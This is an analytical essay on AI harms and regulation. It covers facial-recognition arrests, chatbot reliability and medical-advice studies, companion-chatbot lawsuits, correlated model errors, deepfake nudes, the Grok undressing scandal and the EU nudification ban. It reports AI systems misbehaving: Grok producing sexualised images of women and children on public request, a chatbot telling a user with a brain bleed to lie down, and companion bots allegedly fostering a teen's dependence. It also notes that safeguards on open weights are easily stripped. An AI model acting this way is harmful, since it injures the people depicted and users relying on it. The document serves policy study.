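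A wrongful arrest can continue to harm someone after the case ends. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) describes a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville whose wrongful arrest cost $45,000 and led to a court-ordered separation from his young daughter. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report that should have been removed remained.

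Britain has had similar problems. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) is a solicitor's account of one such arrest. It quotes the association of police and crime commissioners, which acknowledged in a statement on the National Physical Laboratory's tests that the tool was, in some circumstances, more likely to produce false matches for black and Asian people than for white people.

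Many police forces already have rules that should prevent these arrests. Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong* reports that Orlando's official policy treats a facial recognition match only as a lead, but that police there arrested Beau Burgess in 2025 after a search that used a decades-old photo and after a hotel employee picked him out of a line-up. In January 2026, a Reno officer testified that he had needed supporting evidence to arrest Jason Killinger and had none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

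Courts and legislators are starting to give such rules more force. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police can no longer request a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a line-up, and Indiana has a similar law. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio go ahead with a lawsuit against a detective over an arrest for cheque fraud. The judge ruled that the US constitution forbids arrests based on nothing more than "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not decide who should win.

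### Would better models solve the problem?

One might object that these were all failures of weak technology, and that the remedy is a better model. Robodebt used a bad formula, the Dutch model was crude, and the police searched with blurry photos.

Much of this is true. In the fraud example, cutting wrongful flags from 5% to 0.1% would spare 4,851 innocent people, and the office could easily telephone the 99 still flagged. Software that handled poor images well and made equally few errors for every group would have prevented some of the arrests in the table. People would also still make mistakes without models, since caseworkers can be prejudiced and witnesses can misremember a face.

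Some errors come from missing information, which a better model can't supply. A yearly income of A$26,000 could come from steady work all year or from six months of full-time work. From the total alone, even the most advanced model could only guess which. The Australian government needed each person's fortnightly earnings, and with those figures simple arithmetic would have been enough.

Accuracy also doesn't make an unlawful purpose lawful. Suppose 5% of 100,000 parents make an honest mistake on a childcare form, and a perfect model finds all 5,000 with no false flags. If the rules treat mistakes as fraud, the tax authority would wrongly punish all 5,000, more than it would with a worse model that missed some of them. Similarly, if nationality improved the model's predictions, that wouldn't give the authority a right to use nationality.

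A more accurate model may weaken the other safeguards. Suppose caseworkers know that 5% of honest claimants are wrongly flagged, so they check carefully and correct 90% of the 4,950 mistakes. That leaves 495 people wrongly penalised. The office then buys a model that wrongly flags only 1%. The caseworkers come to trust it and correct only 40% of the 990 mistakes, which leaves 594 people wrongly penalised. Whether this happens depends on how the office trains its staff and how much time it gives them to check, but a manager may be tempted to cut both training and checking time after paying for a better model.

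A better model also doesn't change who bears the burden of proof. Angela Lipps spent about six months in jail even though she had bank records showing where she was. A more accurate search might have spared her, but the next person with a false match would be in the same position unless police had to check an alibi before making an arrest. Even if 89% of an office's flags were right, the 99 innocent people it flagged would still need a way to challenge the decision. They might find it harder to get a hearing than before, because officials would have good reason to think anyone the model flagged was probably guilty.

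## Chatbots in high-stakes use and at mass scale

A welfare-scoring or face-search system does one job, and an official normally handles the result before it affects the person concerned. A chatbot answers whatever anyone types, and the user may act on the answer within minutes. Developers usually advertise a chatbot's quality as the share of test questions it answers correctly. That average gives every question the same weight, even though a wrong answer about chest pain does far more damage than a wrong answer about a film.

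Suppose two chatbots each answer 100,000 health questions, of which 1,000 describe emergencies.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to 99,000 minor questions | 1,980 (2%) | 495 (0.5%) |
| Wrong answers to 1,000 emergencies | 20 (2%) | 500 (50%) |
| Share of all answers that are right | 98% | 99% |

Chatbot B mishandles 25 times as many emergencies, but a hospital that saw only the bottom row would choose it because its average is better.

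### Right once or right every time

Google researchers built a test of how reliably models answer easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, often in about a minute. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. From the results, the researchers estimated how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all of 16 tries, four at each variant.

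The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When all 16 answers had to be right, they succeeded 86% of the time on average.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
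| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind on 16 tries. Stronger models are generally more reliable, and the small, fast ones did worst by far. But Gemini 4 Neon beat Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship.

If every try were independent, a model with a 97% success rate would get 16 right in a row only 61% of the time. The best models do better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right in six tries, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking a question again may reveal a mistake if the model answers it inconsistently, but if the model always fails on that question, the second answer may repeat the mistake and seem to confirm it.

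Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of seven earlier models had got wrong, so the models would probably fail less often on ordinary easy questions. Although the researchers had also dropped the questions that people found hardest, human testers who tried one question from each group in the final test got 91% right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested whether those people would be right 16 times in a row.

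People and models fail at different things. The testers did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which the testers found easy, and mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Someone who knows that a model can prove theorems may not think to check whether it has read a medicine label correctly.

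A warning in the answer would help. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. These figures come from an AI judge, and a second judge found less hedging but ranked the companies in the same order. Kelly and colleagues didn't count expressions of doubt in correct answers, so Anthropic's models may hedge more in all their answers, and a warning on every answer wouldn't help readers identify the wrong ones.

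### Knowing when not to answer

A model that doesn't know something can admit it or guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer or answered only in part.

High general capability doesn't guarantee a low hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in Artificial Analysis' index of overall capability in November 2026, but its hallucination rate was 59%, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, although Argon's overall score was nine points below Carbon's. LFM3-1.7B, a very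 small model, has a rate of 8%.

A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% but be useless, so a fair comparison also has to count how much each model knows. The firm's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the published figures imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions. The last two columns give one point for each right answer and subtract either one or ten points for each wrong one.

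| Model | Right | Wrong | Total if a wrong answer costs 1 | Total if a wrong answer costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 67 | −41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | −105 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 28 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is by far the most knowledgeable model and the best choice when mistakes do little harm, such as when someone wants ideas they will check anyway. Argon becomes the better choice than Claude Fable 5.2 once a wrong answer does a little more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong drug dose could easily do ten times as much harm as a right one does good, and at that ratio only the least knowledgeable of the three models does more good than harm.

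The rate also depends on the deployer's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate falls from 11% to 4% when it runs at medium instead of high reasoning effort, so a hospital could change how often its chatbot guesses without changing the model.

### What people do with medical advice

Even a model that gives good answers may not help the person who asks. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised, Oxford-led study of 1,298 UK adults, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

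Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each participant read up to two medical scenarios, chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each group gave 600 responses.

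| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Better than the people using models (1.76 times the odds) | No significant difference |

The models alone identified a relevant condition nearly every time, but people using them did so about a third of the time. The control group, which had no chatbot, did better than the people who used one. Its odds imply that nearly half of its answers named a relevant condition.

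In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, compared with 95% when they worked alone. This was partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of what the model needed. Even when the model did mention a relevant condition, many users didn't include it in their answer. They had to choose among an average of 2.2 suggested conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were right, and they did hardly better than chance.

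Some of the models' advice was also dangerously inconsistent. Two users sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests would not have predicted these problems. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. When they replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and the two groups' results were only weakly related. The AI system that outperformed doctors at diagnosis was also tested on simulated patients, so its results should be treated with caution.

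The three models date from April and May 2024, which made them about two and a half years old by December 2026. Newer models may ask better questions and explain more clearly which suggestion matters most, and either improvement could make a large difference. More medical knowledge would help less with naming conditions, because the old models already did that 95% of the time on their own. Only another trial with real people could measure how much has changed.

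Another limit of the study is that participants were imagining an illness, and somebody with real chest pain might describe it more carefully. Choosing what to do also affects harm more directly than naming the condition, and chatbot users chose about as well as the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Compared with an internet search, these chatbots didn't clearly make people's decisions more dangerous, but they didn't make them safer either, despite the models' medical knowledge.

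### Children and companion chatbots

Bean and colleagues recruited a cross-section of adults. Companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, also attract children and people in distress.

The best-known lawsuit over these products concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into a sexualised and emotionally dependent relationship, and that the company had offered the product to children without adequate protection. The defendants contested the claims, arguing in part that US free-speech law protects chatbot output.

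In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead, ruling that the allegations would support them if true, but not deciding whether they were true. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families who had brought similar cases. Garcia's case therefore produced no verdict on whether the chatbots caused Setzer's death.

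True or not, the allegations have little to do with how well a model scores on tests. A romantic reply that might be harmless to an adult writing a novel could harm a lonely child. The company running the app controls the obvious precautions, which are age checks, limits on certain kinds of conversation, and a way to connect a user in crisis with a person. A more capable model might be better at noticing that a user is in trouble, but it might also be more convincing company, which could deepen the user's dependence.

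### Small effects on millions of people

About one in six American adults, or more than 40 million people, asks a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to surveys that Bean and colleagues cite. If each asked only one question a month and one answer in 10,000 did some harm, more than 4,000 people would be harmed every month.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines the risks that exist only because many people use the same model. It focuses mainly on bias, meaning a tendency to select or frame information in a particular way. A model might lean towards one side whenever someone asks about a political issue, write stories full of gender stereotypes, or treat American customs as normal everywhere. The effect on any one user is too small to notice,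 but the same slant in millions of conversations might gradually change what a society believes.

Suppose 50 million people ask a chatbot about a referendum, and its slant changes the vote of one in a thousand. That is 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close result. The effect would be very hard to prove, because a trial would need nearly four million people in each group to detect it reliably. If those people were split evenly among 50 different models, each with an equally strong slant in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel out, typically leaving a net change of about 7,000 votes.

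Röttger and colleagues stress that a model doesn't need to be at the frontier to cause this kind of harm. Any reasonably capable language model can be biased. The harm also comes from ordinary use, so safeguards that block malicious requests don't prevent it.

Röttger and colleagues compare the risks from a model's reach with those from dangerous capabilities, such as help with a biological attack. Experts disagree about how likely such an attack is, but it could be catastrophic. Reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, so its risks are probably less severe. However, Röttger and colleagues think that harms from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now". They infer this from how many people already use these models, and don't measure how far anyone's opinions have moved. Some harm is probably occurring, but it is much harder to say whether it is large enough to need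 regulation.

Their proposal would at least tell regulators which models are widely used. It works roughly as follows:

1. Every company that gives people access to general-purpose models, and has more than a certain number of users, reports to the regulator each month. The cut-off might be in the thousands, which would cover hundreds of companies.
2. For each model, the company reports how many people sent more than a set number of requests that month. It counts registered users, internet addresses for people who didn't register, and users who connect their own software to the model.
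3. The regulator adds up the reports for each model across all the companies that offer it.
4. If the total passes a trigger, perhaps in the millions, the regulator treats reach as a factor in deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk.

Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing the trigger, because nobody outside the companies knows the current totals. They reject surveys because most people don't know which model they are using, let alone which version. They also reject download counts, which measure a model's popularity but not how many people use it.

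The count would cover only people who interact with a model directly, so it would miss a benefit claimant whose file an official runs through a chatbot. It would give a million requests for recipes the same weight as a million questions about chest pain. It would also leave out people who download a model and run it privately.

A trigger based on reach would bring weaker models under rules designed for the strongest ones. Röttger and colleagues accept that this could distract regulators from what some people see as the most critical risks. It is unclear how many models it would add. The most popular chatbots come largely from companies that also build frontier models, but those companies often give free users a smaller, cheaper model, so the model with the most users may not be the one regulators worry about most.

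### When everyone relies on the same model

When many organisations use the same model to make decisions, its mistakes can also shut the same people out everywhere. Suppose a qualified person applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified candidates. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject this person is 0.2^5, or 0.032%. If all five use one model that gives the same answer every time, the chance is 20%. Among 100,000 qualified candidates, all five employers would reject an average of 32 people in the first case and 20,000 in the second.

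An audit of any one employer would look the same whether errors are independent or shared, because the employer wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates either way. Good candidates also average one wrong rejection in five applications in both cases. If errors are independent, about two thirds of good candidates are wrongly rejected at least once, but almost none are rejected all five times. If errors are shared, a fifth of good candidates are rejected every time and the rest are never wrongly rejected.

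A better model doesn't easily solve this. If the shared model's error rate fell from 20% to 10%, it would still shut out 10,000 people, more than 300 times as many as five independent systems that each have a 20% error rate. To match them, the shared model could make only one mistake in 3,125 decisions.

Real employers would fall between these extremes, because they have different jobs to fill and give their models different instructions. In the next table, the five employers are assumed to all make the same decision in some share of cases and to decide independently in the rest.

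| Share of cases in which the five decide as one | Good candidates rejected by all five, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32 |
| 10% | 2,029 |
| 50% | 10,016 |
| 100% | 20,000 |

Even a 10% overlap multiplies the number of people shut out by more than 60.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) compare this problem with a banking crisis, in which the connections between banks can matter more than the weakness of any one bank. They warn that one biased model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time, and that different models trained on similar data may fail together. They question why large-scale discrimination or false information should count as a systemic risk only when it comes from the most advanced models.

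Humanity's First Exam offers some evidence on how much the errors of different models overlap. Kelly and colleagues looked at groups of four similar questions in which at least three of the 18 models had failed. The question with the most failures received 61% of them, compared with an expected average of 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. They got it wrong in 72% of tries, compared with 3% for the other three questions. People had checked that the logic was the same in all four.

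The models came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of these weaknesses are common to rival companies. It is uncertain how much this matters for hiring, because the questions were puzzles, many of them about pictures, and the researchers had chosen ones that models tend to fail. But the result gives an employer a reason to doubt that a model bought from another company will make independent mistakes.

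Another kind of check could help more. Suppose four of the five employers keep the shared model and the fifth has a person read every application. Even if that person also wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates, the share that all five reject falls from 20% to 4%, as long as the person's mistakes are independent of the model's.

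## Models built or adapted for harmful use

A model that turns a holiday photo into a fake nude harms someone by doing exactly what its user wants, whereas a hiring model harms people when it makes a mistake. Making the fake takes only modest ability, and once a model is good enough for a task like this, more capability adds little to the harm. The harm depends mostly on how much the tool costs, how easy it is to use, how it is distributed, and whether it refuses such requests.

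### When good enough is enough

A better model raises one term in the formula for misuse, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If that chance is already s, even a perfect model can multiply the harm by at most 1/s. This limit is 100 for a cyberattack that works 1% of the time and about 1.1 for a fake picture that already works 90% of the time.

Suppose 100,000 people each try once to make a fake nude, with a model that succeeds 90% of the time.

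| Change | Fake pictures made |
|---|---|
| None | 90,000 |
| A perfect model replaces the old one | 100,000 |
| The old model becomes free and simple to use, and three times as many people try | 270,000 |
| The old model refuses 95% of requests | 4,500 |

The last row assumes that people give up when the model refuses. If they all move to an equally good tool that never refuses, the total goes back to 90,000.

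This argument applies to one harm at a time. A model that makes convincing still pictures may be useless for video, so a better model can make a new harm possible even if it adds little to the harm done with still pictures. More realistic pictures may also do more harm, because more people believe them.

In fraud, cost can matter as much as capability. Suppose one scam message in 10,000 persuades somebody to send $500, so each message earns five cents on average. The scam loses money if a person has to spend 50 cents' worth of time on each message, but it makes a profit if a language model can write and send them for one cent each, even if the messages are no more persuasive. Similarly, a cloned voice only has to fool a worried parent for a few minutes on the phone.

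Americans reported losing about $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. That total includes scams that involved no AI and leaves out unreported losses, so it gives a rough idea of the scale of impostor fraud but doesn't show how much AI has added to it.

### Image models aimed at real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how easily people can get image models designed to depict a particular person. They searched a popular model-sharing site for variants, which are adapted copies of open-weight image models, and found 34,439 labelled for making pictures of real people. Users had downloaded these variants 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 times each.

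Nearly all the targets were women. Of the 100 most downloaded variants, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man, and two depicted mixed groups. Hawkins and colleagues then looked more closely at two families of image models on that site and one other. They found 2,083 variants aimed at real people, 96% of whom were women. Most targets of the popular variants were actors or musicians, but more than 1,000 of the variants on the main site had a label mentioning Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers.

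These variants can also make ordinary portraits, and the study doesn't show how many people used them for sexual images. About 15% were labeled "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". But the site bans sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to hide what a variant is for. Hawkins and colleagues made no pictures, for ethical reasons. One download might lead to thousands of fake nudes or to none. The study's count also leaves out variants that people exchange in private.

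Training the underlying models took far less computation than the EU's threshold for the most advanced models, which is 10^25 operations. The developers of one of the older and most popular models reported about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia's A100 chips. Each chip can perform at most about 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, so the training took no more than 1.7 × 10^23 operations, or about a sixtieth of the threshold. Chips rarely run at more than half their top speed, so the true fraction is probably less than a hundredth. Hawkins and colleagues report that someone can adapt such a model in about 15 minutes on a good home computer, which adds less than a hundred-thousandth to the total computation.

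Better models still made a difference. After a developer released a new family of open image models in August 2024, uploads of variants aimed at real people jumped. In the closer sample, the new family's variants of this kind had about 722,000 downloads on the main site within five months, compared with about 759,000 for the older family's over a much longer period. People evidently wanted the newer models, but some would otherwise have used an older one, so the number of fake pictures may not have grown as fast as the downloads.

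### AI-generated child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. In 2025 it identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

Within that modest increase, there was a large shift from still images to videos. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) reports that 3,443 of those items were videos, and The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 13. Together, the figures imply that the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. The most likely explanation for the new videos is that video models had become good enough. If so, greater capability did create a new form of harm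 here, though the number of still images, which models could already make, did not grow.

The AI-generated videos were also more often in the most severe category under UK law (65%, compared with 43% of other abuse videos), according to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*.

All of these numbers depend on how hard analysts look and what they can reach. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 491 reports that contained realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. (One report can contain many images.) The 2025 total is only about 0.16% of the 312,030 reports that the IWF confirmed that year.

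In the first half of 2026, British children used a service called Report Remove to make 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and the rise may partly reflect more children hearing of the service. But even if AI made only half of the images, they show real children, who may have been targeted by somebody they know.

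### Grok

The biggest scandal over fake sexual images in early 2026 involved Grok, a chatbot from xAI, a leading AI company owned by Elon Musk. Grok has an account on Musk's social network X, where anyone can address it in a public post.

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos by typing a short instruction, according to Newswav. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photos, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual poses. Grok made the pictures and posted them publicly. It made one of them from a selfie that a schoolgirl had taken before school, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

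The *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, each estimated how many sexualized images Grok generated. The *Times* published its count in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the CCDH's method, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* compares the two estimates.

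| | *New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days | 11 days |
| Sexualised images | At least 1.8 million, all of women | About 3 million, of women, men and children |
| Sexualised images of children | – | About 23,000 |
| Basis | Data from X | A random sample of 20,000 of Grok's 4.6 million images |

CCDH judged 12,995 images in its sample, or 65%, to be sexualised, and applied that share to the full 4.6 million. Because the sample is so large, sampling error could change the total by only about 1%. The figure for children is less certain because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 18,000 and 28,000.

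A bigger uncertainty is what counts as sexualised. CCDH used AI to help sort the images, and its category includes pictures of people in bikinis, many of which would be legal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, but the legal definition is narrower than CCDH's category. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million images showed somebody naked without their consent, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

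X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people in photos after that.

Governments reacted quickly, but regulators have been slow to reach decisions. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an inquiry and published an update on it in October. Ofcom also warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against intimate deepfakes.

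The European Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle argues that the Act's rules on systemic risk should have helped prevent the scandal. The Commission had still not finished its investigation on 3 December 2026, more than 11 months after the feature appeared. Vergnolle therefore asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should first enforce the ones it has.

Making these pictures required no unusual capability. Free models had been able to make them for years, and people had used photo-editing software before that, but those methods took some skill and effort. With Grok, a user of a major social network could type one sentence, and the result appeared in public, where the victim and everyone who knew her might see it. In the formula for misuse, X and xAI had greatly increased the number of attempts and probably the harm from each picture.

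The 14 January restrictions support this explanation, because they limited what users could ask for and didn't require a less capable model. A company that runs its own model can make such a change in a day, so xAI could have made it before the launch.

### The EU's ban

EU legislators responded by adding the ban on non-consensual sexual images to the AI Act. The Commission's original proposal to amend the Act, from November 2025, did not include the ban. Member states' governments proposed it in the Council in March 2026, and the Parliament put forward a similar ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

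The text that the European Parliament and Council adopted covers two kinds of material. The first is realistic images, video or audio of "an identifiable natural person’s intimate parts", or of such a person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second is child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it, except where national law permits someone to make it, for example in a police investigation or to test a system's safeguards.

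A company may not put an AI system on the EU market if either of these is true:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

Deployers may not use any AI system to make this material, but they may use a poorly protected system for lawful purposes.

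The table applies these rules to four examples. The answers are interpretations, since no court has ruled on the ban yet.

| Example | What the ban means |
|---|---|
| A crude app that a company advertises for undressing people in photos | The company may not sell it, however simple its model is |
| A leading chatbot that undresses people on request, with no effective filter | The company may not offer it until it adds adequate safeguards |
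| The same chatbot with strong filters, which one deployer manages to evade | The company may offer it but should correct the weakness, and the deployer breaks the law |
| An image model that can make such pictures only after major modification | Its developer may probably release it |

The ban sets no compute threshold or benchmark score. Its recitals say that it "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" of systems that make or edit pictures. The text does list a system's capabilities, along with its design and what it offers users, among the features that can make misuse foreseeable. But a very capable model is lawful if it has adequate safeguards and a lawful purpose, while the crude app in the first row is illegal because of its purpose.

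Which safeguards are adequate depends partly on the product. The recitals mention filtering, training a model to refuse, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. The safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the chance that people make such material. A company that runs its system through a website can also monitor and respond to misuse, so the law can require more of it than of a developer who has publicly released a model's weights. The Commission's draft guidelines on the details are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps comes into force* (2026).

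The ban would not have covered everything Grok did. It excludes partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts, so it doesn't cover most pictures of adults in bikinis. It also excludes cartoonish images and edits that don't expose more of the person. These limits protect ordinary products, such as apps for trying on swimwear, but women whose photos Grok altered in ways the ban excludes would have had to rely on other laws.

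Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, but a week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, as The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports. The Parliament's president said in October that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of its members, mostly women, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026).

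### Can a ban reach private users?

A critic of the ban could say that it misses the people who are hardest to stop. Authorities can trace a company that sells an app through its address and bank account, but someone who runs a downloaded image model at home has no provider watching and can remove any safeguards.

The ban on use applies to deployers, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore seems to fall outside the ban. The person who adapted the model may also fall outside it, because the Act's rules on supplying AI systems concern commercial activity. Many uploaders appear to be hobbyists. Hawkins and colleagues found that the variants aimed at real people on the main site had earned only about $1,500 in tips in total.

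Criminal law can cover some of these cases, and the recitals make clear that the ban doesn't prevent prosecution. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing fake sexual images of somebody without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. But it doesn't require them to criminalise making an image that nobody else ever sees. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) calls on the EU to criminalise AI-generated child sexual abuse material in all its forms.

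The critic is right that the ban can't stop every private user, but it could still prevent much of the harm, depending on how many people would switch to a downloaded model once the easy tools were gone. Suppose 70 of every 100 fake nudes come from apps and online services and 30 from downloaded models, and the ban blocks 90% of the first group.

| Share of blocked users who switch to downloaded models | Fake nudes that remain, out of 100 |
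|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| One third | 58 |
| All | 100 |

Grok's image tool is some evidence that many people would not switch. Models that could make sexualised images had been free to download for about three years, yet Grok's users made millions of them within days of getting a tool that needed only a one-sentence request. Nobody knows how many people were already making such images at home, so this doesn't prove that the easy tool increased the total. But probably not everyone who typed that sentence would have been willing to install and run a model.

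Regulators can also act against the services where people find these tools. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep undressing apps from spreading through their app stores, search results and platforms. It used the Digital Services Act because the companies that distribute an app often aren't the ones that made it.

Model-sharing sites can also limit the spread of harmful models. The site with 34,439 variants aimed at real people forbids photorealistic depictions of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants on it designed to depict children realistically. Its rules on adults were looser, and thousands of variants depicting women with no sign of their consent spread there. A site can evidently keep most of one kind of model out of public view when it tries, although offenders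 can still share models privately.

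## What changes when a model's weights can be downloaded

Most safeguards depend on the developer running the model. The table compares a hosted model, which people use over the internet, with one they download and run on their own computers.

| | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The company can look for abuse in requests and answers | Nobody except the user needs to see them |
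| Account bans | The company can shut out an abuser | There is no account to close |
| Updates | A correction can reach every user at once | Each user decides whether to install a new version |
| Recall | The company can withdraw the model | The developer can stop offering it, but existing copies still work and people can share them |
| Modification | Users can change only what the company allows | Users can retrain the model and combine it with any software |

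People can cheaply remove the safeguards from downloaded weights. An open-weight model often has a hosted version too, with filters and monitoring, but these only restrain people who use that version, and someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to run the downloaded weights instead.

The form of release usually matters less when the harm comes from mistakes. A hiring model that wrongly rejects a fifth of good candidates will do so whether an employer downloads it or uses a hosted version. If the developer corrects a bias, users of the hosted version get the fix at once, while a downloaded copy stays biased until its owner replaces it. But an update can also change the hosted version after an employer has tested it, which can't happen to a downloaded copy.

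### A weaker model that blocks nothing

For deliberate misuse, a simple formula separates what a model can do from what its safeguards stop:

harmful successes = attempts × share not blocked × success rate

The figures below are invented.

| Model | Attempts | Share not blocked | Success rate | Harmful successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong closed model | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 30 |
| Weaker open model | 1,000 | 100% | 20% | 200 |
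| Open model that cannot do the task | 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The weaker open model has a third of the closed model's success rate but produces nearly seven times as many harmful successes. The closed model would have to let through a third of all requests to do as much damage. The last row shows the capability floor again.

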